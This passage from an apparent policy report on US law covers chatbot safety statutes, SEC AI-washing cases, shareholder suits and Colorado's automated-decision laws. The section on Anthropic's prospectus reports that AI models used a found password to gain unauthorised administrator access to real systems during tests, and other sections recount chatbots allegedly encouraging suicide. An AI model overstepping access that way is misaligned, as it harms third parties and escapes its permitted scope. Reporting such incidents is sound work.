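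The duties fall on the "operator", whoever makes the chatbot available to users in California. Some of these duties protect users of any age. The operator must say that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. The operator must also maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm before letting the chatbot talk to anyone. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis line if they express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and the operator must publish its details online.

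This is a better duty than the one in the invented Applicant Fairness Act, which required employers only to keep a written policy, but it is still only a duty to have a protocol. If a chatbot produces dangerous content despite the protocol, a court will have to decide whether the operator broke the law. The Raine case suggests why this matters. According to the complaint, ChatGPT sometimes gave Adam crisis resources, but the harmful conversation then continued.

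Three further duties apply if the operator knows that the user is a minor:

- It must disclose that the chatbot is AI, even if nobody would be misled.
- It must remind the user at least every three hours, during a continuing conversation, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.
- It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

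These duties are fairly modest. Garcia cited reports that people spend an average of just over two hours a day on Character.AI, so a typical user would not see the three-hour reminder. The rule on sexual content also seems to exclude much written roleplay, one of her main complaints.

From July 2027, operators must report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, describing their protocols and stating how many times they referred users to crisis services. An early version of the bill would also have made them count how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide and submit to regular third-party audits, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The final law requires neither. If OpenAI's account of Adam's conversations is right, a case like his would add more than 100 referrals to the company's total, and the report would not have to include anything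 the chatbot had done to encourage him.

The law is stronger on remedies. Anyone who "suffers injury in fact" from a violation can sue for a court order, legal fees and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. This right is not limited to users, so a bereaved parent could probably sue too. The law firm ZwillGen notes that people need not prove a financial loss and that the sums could add up over repeated conversations. If a court counted 20 missed reminders as 20 violations, the minimum would be $20,000. Being able to recover legal fees also lowers Olson's C, the cost of acting, for someone with a small claim.

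The law names no agency to enforce these duties, so enforcement depends largely on whether people sue. It also leaves other laws in place, and families can therefore still bring product liability claims like the Raines'. The table compares the law with what Garcia asked Congress for a month earlier.

| Garcia's request to Congress | California's Senate Bill 243 |
|---|---|
| Protect state product liability and consumer law | Leaves them in place |
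| Prohibit "romantic or sensual" output to children | Covers explicit images and direct encouragement of explicit conduct |
| Require age checks, safety testing and crisis protocols | Requires only the crisis protocols |
| Give parents access to their children's data | No such right |

### The stronger bill and the other states

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 243 and vetoed a stronger bill, Assembly Bill 1064 (the LEAD for Kids Act), on the same day. The vetoed bill would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to a child if the chatbot could foreseeably encourage self-harm, violence or eating disorders, or have sexually explicit conversations. Adopting a protocol would not have been enough to comply. In his veto message, Newsom supported the bill's aim but feared that such broad restrictions could unintentionally ban minors from using these products altogether.

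The governor's concern was reasonable, because developers cannot fully predict what a chatbot will produce. But about two weeks after the veto, Character.AI, one of the main apps, announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The lawsuits and bad publicity had apparently led the company to adopt the kind of ban that the governor did not want the law to cause.

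At least four states have general laws on companion chatbots, with Washington and Oregon joining New York and California in 2026. Colorado's legislature took up chatbots for minors in House Bill 26-1263, separately from its law on automated decisions. In 2025, Utah passed a narrower law on mental health chatbots, and Maine passed one on businesses whose customers might mistake a bot for a person. The protection children get therefore depends on where they live, although a company may find it easier to change its product for everyone than to run a different version in each state.

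### Federal attempts to override state laws

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Displacing state law with federal law is called pre-emption. Goldman noted in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the proposal might also limit lawsuits like Garcia's, depending on its final wording.

In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version of the proposal that exempted laws on children's online safety. But the exemption left out any law that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and a company could claim that almost any law did. Blackburn abandoned the deal, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the whole proposal.

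President Trump returned to the idea in an executive order of 11 December 2025, which told officials to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state AI laws, but not state laws on child safety. The order also criticised by name Colorado's law protecting people subject to automated decisions, on the grounds that a ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might force AI models to produce false results.

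The exemption applied only to the proposed legislation. The order also set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, with no exception for child safety. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress preserve states' "generally applicable" laws protecting children. That description covers a ban on child sexual abuse material, but it may not cover a law written specifically for chatbots, such as Senate Bill 243.

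By May 2026, the department and Elon Musk's company xAI were both challenging Colorado's AI law in court, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026).

This contrast fits the claim that users get better protection than decision subjects, but it probably has a second cause. Protecting children has support in both parties, while many Republicans object to discrimination rules based on outcomes rather than intentions, and their objection is unrelated to children's use of chatbots.

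Neither an executive order nor a set of recommendations can cancel a state law, which would take an Act of Congress or a court ruling. Meanwhile, states continue to act. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October 2026, four months after Florida's. They mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were not, and focus particularly on what it told parents. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans (Arizona's is a Democrat), so the President's party seems divided over how far states should go in regulating AI companies.

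### Why children got a law

Olson's theory fits this case better than it first appears to, because children had organisations to act for them. Torney (2025), in *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*, told the Senate that Common Sense Media serves more than 150 million parents and educators. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which helped bring the Garcia suit, had existed since 2021 to sue social media companies and could apply the same legal arguments to chatbots, so Garcia did not have to start from scratch. Matthew Raine testified as co-founder of a foundation named after his son.

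Olson allowed this exception for groups that can use an existing organisation. It makes his theory harder to disprove, because one can usually find some organisation behind a law after it has passed.

The timing supports the idea of focusing events, at least for the Garcia case. But like the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, the case provided evidence of harm as well as publicity, so the severity of the harm could also explain the timing.

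The severity of the harm does not seem to explain on its own why legislation treats children differently from adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) gives the ages of the five people whose deaths featured in the lawyers' request to group the first eight ChatGPT cases: 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. The three adults had used the same product as the two minors, and their families made similar allegations. Yet the extra duties in California's law apply only when the user is a minor, and the Senate hearing centred on parents and their children.

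Another respectable reason for the difference is that the law generally lets adults take more risks and read what they like. Still, public image seems to explain part of the difference.

Schneider and Ingram's prediction, that children would get some help but less than they need, fits the details best. Public evidence of harm grew during 2025, with the Raine complaint in August and the Senate testimony in September. Yet the final version of Senate Bill 243 no longer required audits or a count of what chatbots themselves did, and the stronger bill failed. This pattern roughly suggests industry influence but does not prove it, because audits cost money and legislators may have worried about small operators.

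Some evidence also supports Trumbull's idea of legitimacy coalitions. OpenAI and Common Sense Media had been promoting rival California ballot proposals on children's AI safety, but in January 2026 they agreed to back a joint one. OpenAI faces dozens of lawsuits, so it has good reason to want to be seen on the side of parents, and it may also want a say in the rules.

California's crisis protocol and right to sue also cover adult users, who can bring the same product liability claims as anyone else. The main gap in their protection is in the kinds of harm the law covers. The protocol, set out in Senate Bill 243, deals with suicide and self-harm, so a chatbot that encouraged someone's delusions without mentioning either might comply fully. Two of the October suits that Tech Justice Law announced are on behalf of Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who say that months of conversation with ChatGPT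 led to psychosis.

### Age checks, privacy and speech

California's extra duties apply only when the operator "knows" that a user is a minor, and ZwillGen asks when an operator would know this. The law does not require operators to check users' ages. An operator that never asks for a user's age may therefore have fewer duties than one that does, which may discourage operators from asking. A child who is asked can also give a false date of birth.

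Mandatory age checks would close this gap, but companies would have to check everyone to identify the children, perhaps by asking for identity documents or a face scan. People tell chatbots about their health, relationships and sexuality, and many would reasonably not want those conversations linked to their passport. Companies can instead estimate age from how someone uses the product, as OpenAI has begun to do, but they will sometimes treat adults as children and miss some children.

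The reply is that not checking ages also harms privacy. Bernard and Hendrix report that the attorneys general accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent or appropriate steps to find out whether users were children. A company that already stores a teenager's most private thoughts does little to protect the teenager's privacy by not checking their age. This is a good answer to the companies, but a weaker one to adults who would rather stay anonymous.

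The free speech objection is the most serious legal threat to these laws. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free speech group FIRE, criticises Judge Conway for giving the First Amendment only a "cursory analysis", although courts had used it for decades to reject similar claims against other media. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argues that she got it wrong. People have blamed books, films and songs for suicides, and if courts had accepted those claims, publishers might have avoided the subject altogether.

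Garcia's side sees the chatbot as a defective product. In a statement published by the Center for Humane Technology, her lawyer Meetali Jain welcomed the ruling for recognising a grieving mother's right to hold companies accountable. Garcia told the Senate that an adult who had sent her son the same sexual messages would be in prison. Unlike a book, a chatbot responds to one particular child, often for months, and its developer can change how it responds.

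Both sides have a point, and the answer may depend on how much speech the rule restricts. A duty to disclose that a chatbot is artificial, or to mention a crisis line, restricts very little. A ban on whole subjects of conversation, as in the vetoed bill, would be harder to defend. Higher courts have given little guidance. The lawyers who asked to group the ChatGPT cases wrote of "a paucity of appellate authority", and because Garcia settled, no appeal court will review Judge Conway's ruling.

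## Investors in AI companies

Investors had strong legal protection long before companies began selling AI products. After the stock market crash of 1929, the US Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933, which governs sales of new shares, and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which governs trading in existing ones. The 1934 Act also created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces both laws. A company can break these laws by lying to investors about its AI, just as an oil company can by lying about its wells.

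The SEC has mostly relied on these older laws for AI too. Its staff have issued guidance and an advisory committee has made a proposal, but EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) notes that neither was a Commission rule.

### AI washing

Lawyers use the term "AI washing" for false or exaggerated claims about a company's AI. The SEC brought its first AI washing cases in March 2024, against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. The SEC (2024) found that both had told clients they were using AI in ways they were not. Delphia had said it used its clients' pooled data to train an AI that predicted which companies would do well. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor".

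Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, according to Kramer Levin's *SEC Takes Action Against AI Washing*, and neither firm admitted or denied the charges. The SEC brought the cases under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, according to Mayer Brown's *Securities and Exchange Commission Brings First Enforcement Actions Over “AI-Washing”* (2024). The clients were arguably users as well as investors, since they had chosen a service that supposedly ran on AI. The SEC helped them because the service handled investments.

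The case of Nate, a private start-up, involved much more money. Its app supposedly used AI to complete online purchases. In an April 2025 notice, *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger*, the SEC accused the company's founder of raising more than $42 million by misleading investors about the app's use of AI. He allegedly claimed that the app completed over 90% of purchases automatically, when the true rate was "essentially zero". According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), the SEC also alleges that he kept engineers on standby during demonstrations to complete the test purchases.

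The Justice Department also brought criminal charges, alleging that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre made the purchases by hand and that the founder told employees to keep the automation rate secret. A news report in June 2022 cast doubt on Nate's claims, and the company closed in 2023. Debevoise's *The SEC and DOJ Signal Continued Focus on AI Washing* (2025) puts the investors' losses at tens of millions of dollars, none of which Nate returned, although the founder had sold some of his own shares at a profit. These are allegations, and neither agency announced a penalty when it brought its charges.

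The contractors in the Philippines matter to the case only because the founder allegedly hid them from investors. The charges do not depend on what Nate paid them or how it treated them.

In October 2026 the SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters that the agency was reviewing what AI companies tell investors. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that the agency's lawyers are looking for at least two kinds of fraud: schemes that use AI to deceive people on social media, and companies' failure to disclose their use of AI properly. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that the SEC took 348 enforcement actions of all kinds in the year to September 2026 and obtained about $1.1 billion, both down from the year before. The SEC's enforcement leaders say they do not measure success by these totals.

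### More lawsuits from shareholders

Shareholders can also sue for themselves, usually through a class action, in which one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) counts the class actions related to AI.

| Year | AI-related securities class actions in US federal courts |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 5 |
| 2021 | 8 |
| 2022 | 6 |
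| 2023 | 7 |
| 2024 | 15 |
| 2025 | 16 |
| January to June 2026 | 15 |

Investors filed 15 AI-related suits in early 2026, a pace that would bring the year's total to 30. The pace may not last, because 12 of the 16 suits in 2025 came in the first half of the year, according to Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings 2025 Year in Review*. The suits also cover more than AI washing. Five of those filed in early 2026, for example, involved data centres.

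All 15 class actions relied on Section 10(b) of the 1934 Act, which bans fraud in connection with buying or selling shares. They made up 13% of the main types of securities class action but 73% of the losses, or $385 billion. This figure measures how far the companies' market value fell when the alleged truth came out, whatever the cause, so it is much larger than what shareholders are likely to recover. A few very large companies account for most of it. Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor, warns in Bloomberg Law's *Big Stock Drops, AI Shape Trends in 2026 Investor Class Actions* (2026) that "a small number of high-impact matters" can shape such trends.

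### How scattered shareholders can sue

Quillmere, a hypothetical listed company, sells software that answers customers' emails. In March it states in its quarterly report that its AI answers 90% of the emails without human help. The true figure is 10%. The share price rises from $40 to $50. In September a newspaper reveals the truth, and the price falls from $52 to $39 in one day.

Unlike most people harmed by AI, Quillmere's shareholders have the advantage of a written record of the false statement. The law requires listed companies to publish regular reports, so there is a dated document to compare with the facts.

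People who sue for fraud normally also have to prove reliance, meaning that they believed the false statement, but most shareholders never read quarterly reports. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court allowed judges to presume that the price in a well-functioning market reflects what a company has said publicly, so anyone who bought at that price relied on the statement indirectly. This makes class actions practical, because thousands of shareholders don't each have to prove what they read. Quillmere could still try to show that its claim had no effect on the price.

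Shareholders also have to show how much the lie cost them. The share price fell by $13, but the newspaper's story may not have caused the whole fall. An economist compares Quillmere with similar companies and concludes that $2 came from a bad day for technology shares and $1 from the unrelated resignation of Quillmere's finance director. That leaves $10 per share for the story. If the lie inflated the price by $10 throughout, each shareholder's damages depend on when they bought and sold.

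| Investor | Bought | Sold | Damages per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired teacher with 100 shares | April, at $50 | Still holds them | $10 |
| Short-term trader | April, at $50 | August, at $52 | Nothing, because the buyer in August paid the inflated price too |
| Early investor | January, at $40 | Still holds them | Nothing, because the lie came later |

The teacher has lost $1,000, but a 1995 law limits the claim if the share price recovers. If Quillmere's shares averaged $45 over the 90 days after the story, someone who had bought at $50 could claim at most $5 per share.

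Judges can be strict about how damages are calculated. In July 2026 a federal appeals court reversed an order that had let Boeing's shareholders sue as a class. Their expert had listed possible ways to calculate damages but had not chosen one or explained how to apply it. Cornerstone Research quotes the court's objection that such a list "isn't a methodology".

Under the 1995 law, judges must presume that the applicant with the largest financial interest should lead the case, which usually means a large fund. Suppose investors bought 20 million Quillmere shares at the inflated price and still hold them, and have lost $200 million in total. A pension fund that owns a million of these shares has lost $10 million, so it has a good reason to supervise the lawyers, and it has the staff to do so.

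But even the fund might not pay for the case. Settlements usually recover only a small part of the loss, so suppose the case costs $3 million and settles for $20 million. The fund's share would be $1 million before costs, so paying for everyone's lawsuit would leave it $2 million worse off. Instead, a law firm covers the $3 million in return for a quarter of the settlement, or $5 million. The remaining $15 million comes to 75 cents per share, so the teacher gets $75 and the fund gets $750,000. If the case fails, the law firm loses its $3 million.

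The law firm therefore has the strongest reason to act, and it can use what it learns from one case in the next. Four firms filed 12 of the 15 AI-related suits in the first half of 2026. Most securities class actions end in dismissal or settlement. Juries decided three in that half-year, an unusually high number. Shareholders won only one of the three, against Elon Musk over statements about fake accounts on Twitter.

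The teacher recovers only $75, or 7.5% of the loss. A well-known objection is that the company or its insurers usually pay, so people who still own the shares partly fund their own compensation. Still, the teacher gets the money by filling in a form, and Quillmere has a reason to be more careful.

### Why shareholders do not need to organise

Olson used small shareholders as an example of a group that fails to act, and the teacher fits his description. Shareholders are protected without having to organise themselves because the SEC, the lead fund and the law firm have a duty or a financial reason to act for them.

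Congress created the SEC after the 1929 crash, which supports the idea that disasters lead to new laws, but important parts of the system came later. Section 10(b) does not mention a right to sue, and judges began to infer one only in the 1940s. The presumption about market prices came in 1988 and the rule on lead plaintiffs in 1995. Besides sympathy for small savers, lawmakers may also have wanted to help honest companies, which can raise money more cheaply if investors trust what they read.

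Other groups cannot easily copy this arrangement. The job applicants in *Mobley v. Workday* are also trying to sue together, and their lawyers could take a percentage of any award. But no market price reflects what the software did to all of them, and each may have been rejected for a different reason. The value of a job they didn't get is also harder to calculate than the value of a stock.

Investors in AI companies are well protected, mostly by laws passed decades before the AI rules of 2024 to 2026, which added little. Because those laws already existed, legislators in 2025 did not have to choose investors over job applicants, and the protection investors have does not show that the new AI rules favour them.

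### What Anthropic told its investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published the prospectus for its initial public offering. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risks took up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the prospectus of its rival SpaceX.

Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that in one case a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, altered settings and gained access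 to an individual's private details. According to Anthropic, there was no sign that the models had any aim besides the tasks it had set them.

That individual was a third party, but the prospectus was written for shareholders. Anthropic presented rapid AI progress as a danger because it might lead to safety incidents, regulation or a worse reputation, which "could adversely affect our business". It mentioned local opposition to data centres because new rules or charges might follow. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing presents such harms only as possible costs to the company.

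Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, runs a register of 103 AI risks that records who was harmed. It includes a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged and a Kenyan worker who labelled traumatic material. He would like Anthropic to publish a separate "Public Risk Statement" about harm to people other than investors. He has an interest in promoting his own register, but he also makes a legal argument. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and Delaware law requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct materially affects. Chakravorti thinks its reports so far describe effort rather than results.

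Long warnings can be a sign of honesty, but they also protect the company, because shareholders find it harder to sue over a risk that was clearly described before they bought shares. Anthropic even warned that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

### Whether this helps anyone else

Investor protection also helps other people to some extent. Anyone can read a prospectus, including legislators, journalists and people who are suing the company. Some of the information is arguably more important to them than to shareholders. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Such an incident could make the shares worthless, and there might be nobody able to pay compensation to bystanders. Action against AI washing can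 also protect customers, who may choose a product because of the same false claims.

The main limit of shareholder suits is that shareholders can recover money for harm to others only if the harm lowers the share price. If hiring software wrongly rejects 10,000 people and each loses $5,000 in wages, they lose $50 million in total. If nobody finds out, the developer's shares do not fall and its shareholders have nothing to claim. If the applicants find out and win damages, the shares may fall, and shareholders can sue if the company misled them about the risk. But any money from that suit would go to the shareholders, and it might come from the same company that owes the applicants $50 million.

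Some harm even raises a company's share price. A company that pays its data workers less may make a larger profit, and it can report that profit truthfully. The SEC can act without a fall in the share price, as the Nate case shows, but only if an investor was deceived.

### A threat to class actions

Investors recover more money through class actions than through the SEC. In 2024, class actions returned $3.7 billion to investors and SEC enforcement returned $345 million, according to *SpaceX’s IPO Asks Investors to Surrender More Than They Realize* by Labaton, a law firm that represents shareholders. The firm has a stake in the comparison, but the difference is more than tenfold.

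In September 2025 the SEC made it easier for companies to avoid these suits. A company cannot sell new shares until its registration statement takes effect, and it usually asks the SEC to set a convenient date. For decades the agency had discouraged companies from requiring shareholders to use arbitration, a private hearing instead of a court case. The SEC announced in *Acceleration of Effectiveness of Registration Statements* (2025) that such a requirement would no longer affect its decision on the date.

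The SEC based its argument on the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925. The Supreme Court has held that other laws override the Act only if Congress clearly intended them to, and the SEC found no such intention in securities law. It added that the Act applies even if separate arbitrations weaken some people's financial incentive to bring a claim. The teacher with a $1,000 loss would probably have no financial incentive left.

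SpaceX, which has owned the AI developer xAI since February 2026, was the first large company to use the new policy when it sold shares that June. Its bylaws send shareholders' disputes to a Texas business court, and to arbitration if that court has no jurisdiction. In Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026), the law professor Mohsen Manesh explains that only federal courts can hear claims under the 1934 Act, so the Texas court would have to refuse the most important fraud claims, which would then go to arbitration.

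Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer* (2026) notes that the bylaws also ban class actions in every forum. Shareholders may sue on the company's behalf, for instance over directors' misconduct, but only if they own at least 3% of its shares. Manesh valued such a stake at roughly $37 billion.

If Quillmere had these bylaws, the pension fund might still find its $10 million loss worth pursuing, but the teacher would have to bring a separate case over $1,000. The ban would therefore bring investor protection closer to what Olson's theory predicts, with large funds protected and small shareholders not.

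Only SpaceX had included a mandatory arbitration clause among the more than 330 companies that had gone public between the SEC's policy change and October 2026, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Why the SEC Should Reverse Course on Shareholder Arbitration Clauses*. One reason may be that large investors can object. Mondaq's *Reactions to the SEC’s Change in Policy to Mandatory Arbitration Provisions* reports that Glass Lewis, a firm that advises funds on how to vote, may recommend votes against some directors of newly listed companies over the issue. Small shareholders benefit from this pressure without having to act themselves.

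Another reason is the law of Delaware, where many large American companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated. A change the state made to its law in August 2025 may forbid these clauses, although a court could decide that federal arbitration law overrides it. The law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock expect some states to allow the clauses because companies want them. They propose that Delaware permit them only in a company's charter, so that directors alone could not impose them on shareholders, according to the summary in Legal Theory Blog's *Kahan & Rock on Delaware’s Newest Dilemma* (2026).

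The courts have not decided whether SpaceX's ban on class actions is valid. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* are certain that someone will challenge it. They also warn that the ban could hurt SpaceX by forcing it to handle an impractical number of separate arbitrations.

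## People judged by automated decisions: Colorado's law of 2024 and its replacement

In May 2024, Colorado passed a law to protect people whom software turns down for a job, a home or a loan. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) describes it as the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States. Legislators postponed the law and then, in May 2026, replaced it before it took effect with a narrower one that starts on 1 January 2027.

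### Two years of delay

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed Senate Bill 24-205 on 17 May 2024 with reservations. In a letter quoted by the National Law Review, he urged legislators to "significantly improve" the law before it took effect. Almost immediately, he signed a second letter with Senator Robert Rodriguez, the bill's main sponsor, and Attorney General Phil Weiser, whose office was to enforce the law. The three promised to change the law, citing the tech industry's concerns, according to The Colorado Sun's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026).

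The law was due to take effect in February 2026. Businesses and consumer advocates could not agree on changes during the regular session of 2025 or in a special session that August, when legislators agreed only to delay the start to June 2026. By then, three publicly negotiated bills to overhaul the law had failed, according to the *2026 Colorado legislative analysis* (2026) by The Sum & Substance, which covers the legislature from a business perspective.

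Polis then set up a working group, which met in private for about six months and published a proposal on 17 March 2026. According to the official record, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), Rodriguez and his co-sponsors introduced the resulting bill, Senate Bill 26-189, on 1 May. The Senate passed it 34–1 and the House 57–6, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

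### The two texts side by side

The table compares the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) with its replacement. Both laws cover consequential decisions. The older law defines "algorithmic discrimination" as unlawful treatment or impact, caused by an AI system, that disadvantages people because of their age, race, sex or another protected characteristic.

| | Senate Bill 24-205 (2024) | Senate Bill 26-189 (2026) |
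|---|---|---|
| **Duty of care** | Developers and deployers must use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable algorithmic discrimination | None |
| **Risk assessments** | Deployers must run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact every year and check it for discrimination | None |
| **Reports to the attorney general** | Developers and deployers must report discrimination within 90 days of discovering it | None |
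| **Notice beforehand** | Directly to the person if possible, with a description of the system | A prominent public notice is enough |
| **Explanation of an adverse outcome** | The principal reasons, and how far the system contributed | Within 30 days, a plain description of the decision and the system's role |
| **Correction** | Incorrect personal data | Incorrect personal data, but not opinions, predictions or scores |
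| **Human review** | On appeal, if technically feasible | If commercially reasonable, by a trained person who can change the decision |
| **Enforcement** | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem (until 2030) |

The new law also covers fewer systems. The old one applied if an AI output "assists" in a decision and could alter the outcome. The new one applies only if the output affects the outcome, as ZwillGen points out, and it excludes trivial or clerical uses.

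The 2026 law is broader in a few places. It has no exemption for small organisations, whereas the 2024 law excused many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from the risk programme and yearly assessments. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the new law also removes conditional exemptions for some federally regulated businesses, so some bank customers may gain. Patients lose protection, because most of the new law applies to Colorado health care providers only when they act as employers. Freelancers, such as data labellers, probably lose it too. The 2024 law covered any "employment opportunity", but the new law requires an employer-employee relationship, which seems to exclude them.

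### One applicant under both laws

Ruth, an invented applicant, is 54 and has supervised warehouse staff for 13 years. She applies for a supervisor's job at a Denver company with 400 employees. The company gets 1,000 applications, and its software scores each out of 100. Recruiters read only the 160 with the highest scores. The software misreads Ruth's CV, records three years of experience instead of 13, and scores her 41. The company rejects her along with 839 others.

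Under the 2024 law, the company would have had to tell Ruth about the software before the decision. After rejecting her, it would have had to give its principal reasons, presumably including too little experience, and say what type of data the software had used and where the data came from. Ruth could then have spotted the mistake, corrected it and appealed to a person.

Under the 2026 law, the company can inform Ruth about the software with a notice beside the online application form. Within 30 days of the rejection, it must describe the decision and the software's role in it. It might comply by writing that it used a score to decide which applications to read, although the attorney general's rules may require more. That description would not mention the three years, so Ruth would have to request the personal data that the company used, find the error and ask for a correction. Her right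 to correction covers the three years but not the 41.

Ruth can also ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". If one in ten of the 840 rejected applicants asks for a review and each review takes half an hour, the company needs 42 hours, or about one person's working week. If all of them ask, it needs 420 hours. The law does not specify whether either workload is commercially reasonable. It does describe the review better than the 2024 law did. The reviewer must look at relevant primary evidence, such as Ruth's CV, and must not default to the software's output.

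Neither law makes the company keep the job open while she appeals.

Suppose the software also treats older applicants worse. It shortlists 40 of the 400 applicants over 50 (10%) and 120 of the 600 younger ones (20%). Ruth cannot see this from her own rejection, however well the company explains it. The 2024 law required the company to look for such patterns every year and to tell the attorney general if it found discrimination. The 2026 law does not require anyone to do this calculation. This seems to be the largest loss in the new law, since a right to an explanation helps one person at a time, and only if that person asks the right questions.

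Ruth can still sue for age discrimination under older laws, and the 2026 law helps her by stating that both the employer and the software's developer may be liable under Colorado's discrimination laws. Workday is disputing developers' liability under other laws in *Mobley v. Workday*. Neither the employer nor the developer can use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination, and Holland & Knight (2026) advised businesses to review their contracts with AI vendors immediately.

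The court would divide the blame. If it awarded Ruth $100,000 and found the developer 30% at fault, the developer would owe $30,000. If the developer goes bankrupt, the new law does not let her collect that share from the employer unless existing law already allows it. The new law also does not help her gather the evidence about the other 999 applicants that she would need to win.

If the company ignores her requests, she can complain to the attorney general but cannot sue under either Colorado law. For the financial year 2026–27, the Colorado General Assembly gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the new law, assuming the department would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office has brought and how many companies it has given time to fix a violation.

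### Whether the first law could have worked

The Sum & Substance reports that most parties called the 2024 law unworkable because of its "hefty disclosure requirements and burdensome appeals processes". It also reports that AI companies were holding off on investments in Colorado or leaving the state.

The text partly supports these critics. An employer had to guard against "reasonably foreseeable" discrimination by software it had not built, while the developer could withhold trade secrets. The word "assists" could cover tools that played only a small part in a decision. Ruth's employer would have had to give reasons for 840 rejections, and with some modern systems it is hard to say reliably why one person got a lower score than another.

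The law's drafters had anticipated several of these complaints. In a case brought by the attorney general, a company that had followed the law's requirements was presumed to have used reasonable care. It also had a defence if it found and fixed a violation itself while following a recognised risk management framework. One assessment could cover several similar systems, and small employers could rely on the developer's assessment. American lenders, meanwhile, have long had to tell applicants why they were refused credit.

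Javier Mabrey, a Democratic state representative, saw the difficulty of explaining these systems as a reason to regulate them. He told The Colorado Sun that "black boxes" were deciding who gets hired and housed, and that even the companies that make and use them sometimes don't know how they work.

The objection to the law's breadth seems fair, and the new definition largely deals with it. But the objection doesn't explain why legislators also dropped the yearly assessments for software like the system that rejected Ruth, which clearly determines who gets considered. Since the law never took effect, nobody knows what those assessments would have cost or how much discrimination they would have found.

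### Who agreed to the replacement

The working group included representatives of labour as well as of tech, business and the legal profession, so it would be misleading to say that companies weakened the law while the people it protected were absent. According to The Sum & Substance, the group won agreement from interests ranging "from Big Tech to the ACLU of Colorado", the state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union.

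The People's Alliance for Responsible Technology, a coalition of labour and consumer groups, welcomed the new law. Its spokesperson, Kjersten Forseth of the union federation AFL-CIO, called it "a good first step" and was pleased that there was now a way to hold developers accountable for discrimination. The Colorado Technology Association, the industry's trade group, called it a compromise and "a more balanced path forward". Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, said "everybody lost and everybody won".

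In theory, the labour and consumer groups had a strong position, because the stricter 2024 law would have taken effect in June if the talks had failed and legislators had done nothing. But legislators had already postponed it once to allow more time for talks, and they could easily have done so again. The groups may therefore have preferred a weaker law that would take effect, since the stronger one might never do so. Mabrey voted for the bill because he thought some regulation was better than none, though he said it did "nowhere near enough" and wanted people to be able to sue.

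Two other bills from the same session had different outcomes for decision subjects. *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (Vivek, 2026), a summary for the legislature, lists a new law on how health insurers use AI when they review whether to cover treatment. But Polis vetoed House Bill 26-1210, which would have stopped companies from using surveillance data to set individual prices and wages. He objected that it would "capture innocuous uses of technology", according to Axios' *Colorado Gov. Jared Polis vetoes bills to regulate tech industry* (2026).

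### The chatbot law and the mother who opposed it

While legislators were narrowing the law on automated decisions, they were also passing House Bill 26-1263 on chatbots, which Polis signed on 29 May. It too starts on 1 January 2027. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), operators must estimate users' ages, disclose that the chatbot is AI, and have a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm. For users they know to be minors, they must also:

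- avoid points or rewards that encourage the child to keep using the chatbot;
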